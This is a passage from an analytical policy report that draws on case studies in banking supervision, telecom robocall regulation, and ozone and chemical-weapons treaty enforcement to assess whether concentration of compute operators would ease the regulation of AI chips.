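Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale are often cited for the view that concentrated banking systems have fewer crises. *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007) gives the usual reasons. Banks with little competition earn higher profits, which absorb losses and give the owners more to lose by taking big risks. Larger banks can spread their loans over more places and industries. Some economists add that a few banks are much easier to supervise than many.

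Other economists reply that large banks tend to be more complex, so one large bank may be harder to monitor than many small ones. The earlier staffing example depended on the same point.

Large banks may also take more risk because they expect the government to rescue them. Suppose a bank borrows $100 billion and has a 2% chance each year of failing and losing half its lenders' money. The lenders would want about 1% a year extra to cover that risk, costing the bank $1 billion a year. If they are sure the government would repay them, they ask for nothing extra, and the bank avoids that cost. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks. The Comptroller of the Currency, whose office (the OCC) supervises national banks, then told Congress that the government would not let the 11 largest banks fail.

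### Crises in 69 countries

Beck and colleagues tested these ideas on data from 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. They counted a banking crisis as systemic if the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits, nationalized banks on a large scale, or spent at least 2% of national income on rescues, or if bad loans reached 10% of banking assets. There were 47 such crises. They measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of all banking assets, which averaged 72% and was lowest in the United States, at 19%.

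The study used a logit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of an event while holding the others constant. Countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises, even after allowing for economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other influences. The effect may be weaker where concentration is already high, according to NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study.

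The researchers then tested why concentrated banking systems had fewer crises. If the reason is that supervisors have fewer banks to watch, the effect should disappear when the comparison allows for the number of banks, but it remained. It also remained when they allowed for limits on what business banks could do and for the strictness of capital rules, which set how much of its own money a bank must have. It disappeared when they allowed for the size of the economy, or for average bank size and limits on foreign lending together. This suggests that large banks avoided crises mainly by spreading their loans more widely. Langton's *Concentrated banking systems less prone to crises* reported that the researchers had earlier thought easier monitoring was a possible explanation, but the 2007 study found no support for it.

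That is weak evidence against the monitoring claim, because the number of banks is a crude measure of how hard a supervisor's job is. The data on regulation came from a 1999 survey, after the crises, and Beck and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

The data also end in 1997. In October 2008 Iceland's three big banks, whose assets were about ten times the country's annual output, collapsed within days of each other. A parliamentary commission found that the supervisor's resources had not kept up with the banks' growth. The supervisor was too small to examine the big banks even though there were only three of them.

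### Canada and the United States

No Canadian bank failed in the financial crisis of 2008, while 465 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012. In the Great Depression the United States lost about 9,000 banks in four years and Canada lost none.

Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, trace the difference between Canadian and US banking to the early nineteenth century. Canada's banks could open branches across the country, and a few national banks came to dominate. American states chartered their own banks and restricted branches, which produced thousands of small banks. In 1980, the US had 12,735 banks with less than $100 million in assets and only 192 with more than $1 billion, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) *History of the Eighties*.

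By the end of the twentieth century, Canada's banks had also taken over most mortgage lending and investment banking, and a single regulator supervised all of it. In the United States, much of the same risk was outside ordinary banks, in investment banks and money market funds, and several agencies shared supervision. A bank could even change regulators, as Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, did in 2007 when it left the OCC for the agency that supervised savings institutions.

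This comparison cannot show how much the number of banks matters, because so much else differs. A bank with branches in every province can cover losses in one with profits from another, which a bank in a single Kansas town cannot do. Canadians who borrow more than 80% of the price of a house from a bank must have mortgage insurance. The Canadian government also helped the banks through the crisis by buying C$69 billion of insured mortgages from them. America's small banks did not cause most of the damage in 2008. Many of them failed, but the panic spread from large companies such as Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that the bank regulators did not supervise.

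Canada's banking sector is also not especially concentrated. Its three largest banks held 58% of assets by Beck and colleagues' measure, three times the American share but below the average for the 69 countries.

Canada's stable banks have not always obeyed the rules. In 2024 the US arm of TD, Canada's second-largest bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and the group agreed to pay about $3 billion. A few months earlier, Canada's anti-money-laundering agency had fined TD C$9.2 million for compliance failures in Canada.

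### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) were American lenders that took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1980, about 4,000 had federal insurance. When interest rates rose sharply, S&Ls had to pay more on deposits than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages, and hundreds became insolvent.

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings and loans (S&Ls), was poorly prepared, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. In 1984 it paid its examiners $24,775 on average, while the three federal bank regulators paid between $30,764 and $37,900. S&Ls regularly hired away its experienced examiners. Until 1984 the Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers. California cut the staff that supervised its state-chartered S&Ls from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983, the year a new state law gave those S&Ls unlimited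 authority to invest in real estate. Regulators approved 492 new S&Ls between 1980 and 1986.

The table counts an S&L as insolvent if it owed more than its assets were worth, leaving out intangible assets such as goodwill.

| Year | Insured S&Ls | Insolvent S&Ls | Assets of insolvent S&Ls | Failures that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3,993 | 43 | $0.4 billion | 11 |
| 1982 | 3,287 | 415 | $220 billion | 73 |
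| 1984 | 3,136 | 695 | $360 billion | 26 |
| 1986 | 3,220 | 672 | $343 billion | 65 |
| 1988 | 2,949 | 508 | $297 billion | 190 |

In 1984 there were 139 insolvent S&Ls for each enforcement lawyer. The lawyers pursued only the strongest cases and compromised on terms to avoid a contest, which left few precedents for later cases.

More examiners and lawyers would not have solved the whole problem. Closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, and the insurance fund had $6.3 billion. Many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper and would end when interest rates fell. The Board had also loosened its accounting rules so much that only 71 S&Ls were insolvent under them at the end of 1984. It could not act until an S&L failed that test.

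The shortage of examiners probably did more harm after 1982, when new laws let S&Ls make much riskier loans. Their assets grew 56% in three years, and many lent to property developers. Judging these loans takes more skill than checking home mortgages, and supervision was at its weakest in those years. In the Southwest, examinations fell by a third after the regional office moved from Little Rock to Dallas. In 1985 the Board moved its examiners off the federal payroll to escape limits on pay and staffing. By about 1989 the S&L regulator had some 1,800 examiners, according to FDIC testimony.

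*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut, reports that 1,043 S&Ls with $519 billion in assets failed from 1986 to 1995, at a cost of $152.9 billion, of which the public paid $123.8 billion. The total cost was about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent S&Ls in 1983. The paper lists too few examiners as one of ten causes, along with interest rates, looser capital rules and the delay in funding the insurer.

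A few large S&Ls would have lost money on fixed-rate mortgages too, since the law had steered the whole industry into them. But in 1983 the Board could have put experienced examiners into five companies and watched their property loans, which it could not do with more than 3,000.

The S&Ls were small but had political influence. Their trade association had helped write the law governing their supervision, and when the Board tried to crack down in 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought it.

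### Examiners who stay and examiners who visit

Until the early 1970s, federal regulators examined every bank about once a year, whatever its size, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. In 1980 the OCC spent 70% of its effort on banks that held 20% of the assets it supervised, which was about nine times as much effort per dollar of assets as it spent on the larger banks. The OCC's work on a bank evidently grew much more slowly than the bank's size, though the effort it spent on large banks may not have been what they needed.

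The Comptroller thought his examiners were spending their time in the wrong places. He lengthened the normal gap between examinations of small banks from 18 months to three years, and in 1986 the OCC put resident examiners in the 11 largest multinational banks.

Bank regulators had also been cutting staff to save money and relying more on computer analysis of banks' reports. Federal and state agencies had 7,165 examiners in 1979 and 6,132 in 1984. The number of banks in serious trouble rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985. The average gap between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. At the end of 1986, the FDIC supervised 1,814 banks that nobody had examined for three years. In 1991 Congress required an on-site examination every year, or every 18 months for small banks in good condition.

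Teams from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervise the largest banks all year, often from the banks' own offices, and include specialists in areas such as trading or cybersecurity. Examiners visit a smaller bank for a few weeks every 12 or 18 months, with the longer interval now open to healthy banks with less than $3 billion in assets. On each visit, they look at a sample of the bank's loans, question its managers and rate it from 1 to 5. Between visits, analysts read its quarterly reports.

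Even a permanent team of examiners can't see everything a bank does. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, but none in the unit whose London traders were then running up losses that eventually passed $6 billion.

### Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank

Wells Fargo was among the banks with resident examiners. Its staff were under pressure to meet sales targets and opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that they had opened perhaps 3.5 million of these accounts between 2009 and 2016. It fired about 5,300 employees over the practice.

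People reported the practice, as the earlier argument about detection without inspectors predicts. The OCC's own review in 2017 found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. They raised the complaints with an executive, but the review found no sign that they had followed up. The Los Angeles Times published the story in 2013, and federal regulators announced fines in September 2016.

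In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank improved its management. The limit lasted until June 2025 and punished the bank without closing anybody's account. A government could similarly limit how many chips a hyperscaler adds, which would hurt the company without cutting off its customers.

Neither level of supervision covered Silicon Valley Bank well. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, passing the $100 billion threshold at which the Federal Reserve moves a bank to a team for larger firms. The new team had to get to know the bank while it was still growing. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

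In the Federal Reserve's review, its vice chair Michael Barr found that the Fed's own staff had not understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had been slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff had started work on an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not finished it. Barr also blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and noted that the Fed's supervisory staff had shrunk 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banks' assets grew 37%. Another governor, Michelle Bowman, objected that the review was the work of one board member and called for an independent review.

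Some compute operators are growing faster than Silicon Valley Bank did. If a regulator used different teams to supervise large and small operators, a neocloud could pass from one team to the other just when it most needed supervision.

### HSBC and "too big to jail"

The case of the British bank HSBC is the closest precedent for the customer checks that governments want from compute operators. Its American arm was supposed to watch payments for signs of money laundering, but in the late 2000s it put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers from there. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the bank.

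HSBC could easily afford better controls against money laundering. Its American arm had 92 full-time employees working on this in January 2010 and about 880 by May 2012, when prosecutors were investigating. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that the bank's regulator, the OCC, had raised more than 80 concerns about money laundering with HSBC over about five years without taking any enforcement action.

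In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion, about five weeks of the group's pre-tax profit, and to accept an outside monitor. In return, prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for five years and then dropped them. No HSBC executive was prosecuted.

A money laundering conviction would have required the OCC to consider revoking the American arm's licence. According to a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the Justice Department's own money laundering section had recommended prosecution, but senior officials overruled it, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. Britain's finance minister had warned American officials of that risk in a letter. In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he later qualified the remark.

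In the same year as the HSBC settlement, the Manhattan district attorney charged Abacus Federal Savings Bank, a small family-run bank in New York's Chinatown, with mortgage fraud. A jury acquitted it in 2015. The two cases are not directly comparable because the prosecutors and offenses differed, but Abacus was too small for anyone to have to consider how its closure would affect the world economy.

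Prosecutors have since become more willing to convict large banks. BNP Paribas, the biggest French bank, pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions in 2014, and TD's American arm pleaded guilty to money laundering in 2024. Both banks stayed open. A large bank faces fines that the government can collect in full, and sometimes a conviction, but it has little reason to fear closure.

### What carries over to compute

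Regulators could find American banks even when there were more than 12,000 small ones, because nobody can legally take deposits without a licence. Compute operators need no such licence, so having only a few of them would help a regulator find them all much more than it does in banking. A government could also copy banking and require operators to register, and the regulator would then have to search only for those that ignored the requirement.

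Concentration helped supervisors monitor banks more than it helped them enforce the rules. The OCC could keep examiners permanently in 11 banks, but not in thousands. At HSBC, Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank, however, supervisors knew of serious problems well before they acted. HSBC was large enough to increase its compliance staff almost tenfold in two years, but it did so only under the threat of prosecution. The banks' size also made them harder to punish, except through fines and limits on growth.

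Small S&Ls were also hard to punish because the government had promised to repay their depositors and could not close them without first finding the money. Closing a neocloud would hurt its customers and lenders, but the government would not have to pay anyone. However, deposit insurance also gives a government a direct financial reason to examine even the smallest bank, and insured banks must accept examination as a condition of the insurance. A compute regulator would have no such reason, and no such condition to impose, unless a law created them.

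Banking also has an established profession of examiners. Fully training one takes three to five years, according to the FDIC. From 1986 to 1992, about half of the FDIC's supervisory staff were assistants with less than three years' experience, and senior colleagues had to take time from examinations to train them. Financial regulators have begun to oversee cloud companies that banks depend on, but a regulator of compute would have to train most of its first examiners itself, with few experienced people to teach them.

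## Telecoms: large carriers and small call providers

American phone service went from one dominant company to a very large number of providers in about forty years. Until 1984, AT&T ran about four-fifths of the country's local phone lines and carried nearly all long-distance calls. That year it gave up its local companies to settle a Justice Department lawsuit that had begun in 1974. A 1996 law opened local service to competitors, and the internet later let companies sell phone service without owning lines. Many of them use voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which sends calls as internet data.

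By 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, had about 9,300 filings in its database of companies that start, pass on or deliver calls. This figure is calculated from the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), in which staff counted 105 filings, or 1.13% of the total.

### How call authentication works

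Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded message. Many illegal ones show a false caller number, so a call from a scammer abroad seems to come from a neighbor or a bank. Carriers used to trust the caller numbers they received from other carriers. That became dangerous once there were thousands of companies, because a scammer needs only one that doesn't check its callers.

The remedy is a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Suppose a customer of a small VoIP company calls someone on Verizon's network. The small company grades the call A if it knows both the customer and the customer's right to use the number, B if it knows only the customer, and C if it is passing on a call from elsewhere and can't vouch for it. It then signs the call digitally. Verizon checks the signature to see which company signed the call and what grade it gave. Verizon can use that information to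 decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam, and investigators can use it to trace the call.

A company needs a token from an industry body to sign calls, and it must first register with the FCC to get one. Phone companies run the token system themselves, partly because they expected to adapt faster than a government could, according to STI-GA (2026), which sets the system's policies.

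A valid signature can show that a number is genuine, but the FCC acknowledges that it often doesn't show who is calling. The signature can also get lost when a call crosses older, non-internet equipment. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a software vendor's summary of comments to the FCC, lists lost signatures and companies giving calls undeserved A ratings as the most common complaints.

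### Extra time for the small providers

Congress told the FCC to make phone companies adopt the system on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021, and allowed delays in cases of undue hardship. The FCC gave companies with 100,000 or fewer lines two more years. Like other exemptions for small firms, this left a gap because scammers could use the many companies that didn't have to sign calls.

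In December 2021 the FCC cut the extension to one year for small companies without their own facilities. It cited evidence that they were the source of what it later called "a large and disproportionate amount of robocalls", but gave no percentage. According to Fierce Wireless' *FCC pushes up STIR/SHAKEN deadline for small voice providers*, the change affected 328 of the 1,768 companies that had filed data, or about 19%. Small companies with their own facilities kept the full extension, but any small company that the FCC caught originating illegal robocalls had 90 days to adopt the system.

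The FCC had stopped looking only at size. A rural phone company with poles and cables has a fixed presence, unlike a company that rents software and sells calls over other companies' lines.

### Cutting off 1,200 companies at once

Every phone company must file a certificate in the Robocall Mitigation Database describing how it authenticates calls and keeps illegal ones off its network. Other companies may accept calls only from companies in the database, so a company the FCC removes can no longer reach the US phone network (the law firm Wiley, *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2025).

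The FCC gave 2,411 companies until the end of 2024 to correct deficient filings, according to MS Law Group's *FCC Cracks Down on VSPs* (2025). It removed 185 companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database on August 6, 2025, and over 1,200 more on August 25 (FCC, 2025). The software vendor TransNexus calculated that the two rounds removed about 13.7% of the certificates on file (*FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*, 2025). If all the removed companies were among the 2,411, more than half of that group never corrected their filings, though some may have gone out of business.

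In the earlier invented example, each operator needed at least two examiners. At that rate, 9,300 phone companies would need 18,600 examiners, many times the FCC's entire staff. The FCC managed without them because it could check filings in bulk and other phone companies carried out the punishment. Those other companies had two business days to stop taking calls from the companies on the list. This case is the best evidence so far that a regulator can discipline a market of thousands of companies.

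But the FCC removed these companies for bad filings, which don't prove that they carried illegal calls, and a scammer who files properly can stay. Tracing suspicious calls is a better test. Phone companies must answer within 24 hours when the FCC, the police or the industry's tracing group asks about one. On November 13, 2026, the FCC removed eight companies that had ignored several such requests, bringing the total removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

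The results are hard to judge. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, about 180,000 a year, and In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes the total as significantly lower than before. But the count leaves out people who have given up complaining, and the period ended before the large removals. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) said scammers were still using the growing number of VoIP companies to get around authentication and tracing. In July 2026 it proposed to make more companies file, collect more information from them and screen new entrants, according to Wiley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

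### Removing Huawei's equipment

The US government has also had to make phone companies stop using equipment it considered a security risk, and this was much easier with large carriers. In 2010 Sprint, then one of the biggest mobile carriers, kept the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of a major network contract after Commerce Secretary Gary Locke called Sprint's chief executive about security. It would have been impractical for Locke to call every rural carrier, and many of them bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap.

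Congress later set up a program to pay carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. Carriers with more than ten million customers aren't eligible. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of costs, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the agency could at first cover only about 39.5% of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which the agency has since repaid from a sale of radio spectrum.

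Most of the carriers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. By June 15, carriers with two million or fewer customers had certified that the work was complete on 53 of their 126 projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Six months earlier they had finished only 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others got extensions. In their latest updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or site access.

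The program also took a lot of administrative work. By the end of May 2026, the FCC and the accounting firm Ernst & Young had received 57,743 claims for reimbursement, and the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion. The FCC also proposed fining Stealth Communications $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors into two sites.

The government paid the small carriers' cost of complying, which lowered C in the compliance model. But more than six years after Congress passed the law, fewer than half of their projects were finished, and the unfinished networks still connect to other carriers' networks.

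### Salt Typhoon and the largest carriers

Size did not protect the largest carriers from Chinese hackers. In September 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into American phone networks. Officials later said the hackers had targeted nine companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stolen call recordings and a large number of call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The hackers also targeted presidential campaigns.

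The hackers used publicly known weaknesses and other avoidable ones, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). SemiAnalysis found the same kind of failure at neoclouds with far smaller budgets. The case shows how much an attacker can gain from a few break-ins when a few companies carry most people's calls. It doesn't show that large carriers are more careless than small ones, since spies have more reason to attack the large ones.

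In January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. The law, CALEA, requires carriers to build their systems so that police with legal authority can listen in, and forbids them to let anyone else do so from their switching premises. The FCC concluded that carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. It also proposed requiring phone companies, broadcasters and others to write security plans and keep them up to date.

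Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. In October 2025 they described what carriers were doing instead, including updating software faster, tightening access controls and sharing more information about threats. On November 20 the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority held that the law covered only interception inside switching premises, and that the FCC had to write rules before it could enforce the law. It also called the ruling ineffective and preferred voluntary cooperation with carriers.

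Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, writing that the attack had shown "how few incentives exist to force companies to address the vulnerabilities" (Gomez 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). The majority's reading of the law is plausible, so the reversal alone doesn't prove regulatory capture. But the FCC could have fixed the legal problem by writing proper rules, and it dropped those too.

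On July 29, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the FCC should have submitted the reversal to Congress, which could then vote to overturn it (GAO, *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). In September, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would have government and industry write voluntary security practices for carriers within 18 months (Starks, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, 2026).

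The FBI said in 2026 that the threat was "still very much ongoing", according to The Straits Times' *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access*. In November 2026 a lawsuit made public a 2022 report that the federal cybersecurity agency had commissioned and then withheld. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks.

A House committee found another gap in August. The FCC had barred three Chinese state-owned carriers from the US market but never required them to remove their equipment from other companies' data centers, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*. American carriers still had connections to such equipment, and the links between carriers and data centers are not directly regulated.

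### Qwest's refusal

A concentrated market also makes it easier for a government to get cooperation it has no legal right to. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect calls and call records without the court orders that the law normally required. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, leaked in 2013, three companies gave the agency access to about 81% of the international calls into and out of the United States, including 39% through the largest alone.

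USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, which provided local service in 14 western states, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take the request to the court that oversees intelligence surveillance, and the agency declined. The newspaper also reported that NSA officials had told Qwest that other carriers were cooperating, and had suggested that it might lose classified contracts if it refused. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had retaliated by withholding contracts, but he made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him.

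If each carrier independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing an unlawful request, there is about a 51% chance that three carriers will all agree and about a 1% chance that 20 will. In practice the chances aren't independent, since hearing that everyone else has agreed puts pressure on a company to do the same. The NSA also didn't need every carrier to cooperate, and Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers. But it gave the public an example of a company that had asked for a court order, and gave other carriers' customers an alternative. In 2008 Congress gave the companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits over it.

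If a compute regulator required a few hyperscalers to record who uses their chips, those records would create a similar temptation. An official could ask the companies for a political opponent's records, and a foreign spy could steal them. Requiring a court order before operators disclose a customer's work would help, but only if operators insist on seeing the order.

### Why operators can't disconnect each other

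The phone industry can easily punish a small VoIP company because the company needs large carriers to deliver its calls. If they cut it off, it can't sell its service. A neocloud doesn't depend on Amazon or Microsoft in this way, since customers can reach its chips over any internet connection. A list of banned compute operators would therefore not work by itself.

The government could instead order chipmakers, landlords or power companies to stop dealing with operators missing from an official register. Power companies could stop an operator immediately, if a state or federal law let them. Cutting off chip sales would take longer to work, because the operator could keep renting out the chips it already has, as Megaspeed can after its blacklisting. Internet providers could block an operator's addresses, but a customer abroad might still reach it through another network.

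Tracing would transfer to compute more easily. When compute passes from an owner to a reseller to a customer, each company knows whom it billed, just as each phone company knows who handed it a call. A regulator could require each company to answer within 24 hours and follow the chain. It could also copy the grades, with an A for a customer whose owners the operator has identified, a B for one whose name it has checked, and a C for compute sold through someone else. Operators would have the same reason as phone companies to give out too many A's, so the regulator would have to check a sample.

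## Chemicals: a few producers and thousands of plants

The FCC could cut off 1,200 small phone companies because their calls had to pass through other companies' networks. Similarly, a few companies make some chemicals that thousands of factories buy, so a government that controls the producers may not have to watch the buyers. In AI compute, likewise, a few chipmakers supply a larger number of operators.

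### The companies that made CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation.

Few companies made CFCs. A survey by the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), listed 20 companies, including one that had already stopped production. The other 19 made 287 million of the estimated 310 million kilograms of CFC-11 produced worldwide in 1981. The accountants who compiled the survey did not check the companies' answers and had little information about other producers. They estimated Soviet output by assuming that it had kept growing at its earlier rate, and they assumed that China made none.

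The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity in the mid-1970s. It resisted regulation for more than a decade, arguing that the science was uncertain and the cost too high, but in 1986 it endorsed an international limit. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the change partly to DuPont's commercial interests. An American ban on CFCs in most spray cans had left producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than ten years. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs.

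In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end it altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe also credit the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the threat of stricter American rules. They conclude that the large producers gained from the treaty, while small ones, especially in developing countries, lost because they could not compete in the new chemicals.

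Because there were few producers, they could act together more easily. Thirteen of them founded joint programs to test the safety of substitutes, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. The companies that used CFCs ranged from refrigerator repair shops to electronics manufacturers and were too diverse to coordinate in the same way. But DuPont had been just as dominant when it opposed regulation, and by 1986 it could expect to profit from a ban. A compute rule that took business away from the hyperscalers and gave them nothing in return would not give them that incentive to support it.

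### How air samples exposed new production

Governments had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster each year as these stocks ran down.

The fall in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, to 67,000 tonnes. They measured the gas at stations around the world, far from any factory.

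Two other measurements pointed to new emissions and their source. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so a larger difference suggests a larger source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, high autumn readings of CFC-11 had also begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases when the wind carried air from eastern Asia.

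The team then looked for innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the estimated increase. Demolishing old buildings would have released the gas from their insulation, but only slowly, and probably in rich countries first. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably in small amounts, most of which they would capture. The remaining explanation was unreported production.

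Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to narrow down the location. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined the stations' readings with weather models that simulate how pollution travels. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before 2013, and came mainly from Shandong and Hebei, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes.

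Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, obtained evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Company executives told them this was common in the industry, EIA said when it released its report *Blowing It* (2018). Small manufacturers in a Shandong town described CFC-11 to The New York Times as the cheaper choice.

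China inspected factories and announced tougher enforcement. Its plastics trade association asked companies to boycott illegal foam chemicals, according to EIA. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop, which came before the pandemic (*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, 2021). CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

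The inspectors found only small amounts of production. Most of the gas stays in the foam at first, and allowing for this, Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Illegal producers may have stopped because they expected someone to find them. Air samples linked at least 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China, but by 2021 nobody had identified where the rest came from. The violation had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it.

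The Montreal Protocol worked well while production stayed with known companies. Once unknown companies started making CFC-11, governments had to deal with many scattered foam factories that they had not needed to supervise before. Smugglers could similarly weaken a rule that relied on chipmakers to control who gets AI chips, though copying an advanced chip is much harder than making a gas that companies have produced since the 1930s.

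### Inspecting plants for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, cannot rely on regulating a few producers, because ordinary factories make or use many of the chemicals that go into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, therefore inspects industrial plants worldwide. The treaty classifies plants mainly by the chemicals they handle rather than by the size of their owners.

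The numbers of sites below are approximate. The inspections are those of 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel.

| Class | Examples | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2019 | Average gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemicals with few uses except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | 27 | 11 | 2 to 3 years |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 200 | 42 | 5 years |
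| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 400 | 19 | 21 years |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making other organic chemicals | 4,300 | 169 | 25 years |

The last class had about 70% of the inspections but almost 90% of the sites. It covers sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals not on the three lists, and sites with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

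Some small plants in this class worry inspectors more than bigger ones. A huge plant that makes a single product around the clock would be hard to convert to weapons production. A small plant that makes pesticide ingredients in batches already switches between products, and may have equipment that can handle toxic chemicals. The OPCW chooses sites to inspect partly at random, but gives extra weight to those that seem to matter more based on their declarations.

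Sites in countries with large chemical industries are the least likely to be inspected. For the bottom two classes of sites, the treaty limits each country's inspections to three plus 5% of its declared sites in those classes, up to 20 a year. A country with 40 such sites could get five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 could get 20, or one for every 50.

A plant in the last class has about a 4% chance of a visit each year, far too low to deter the small operator in the earlier compliance example. Inspectors also give five days' notice and stay for at most 24 hours, so a visit may not reveal a violation. Any member country can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

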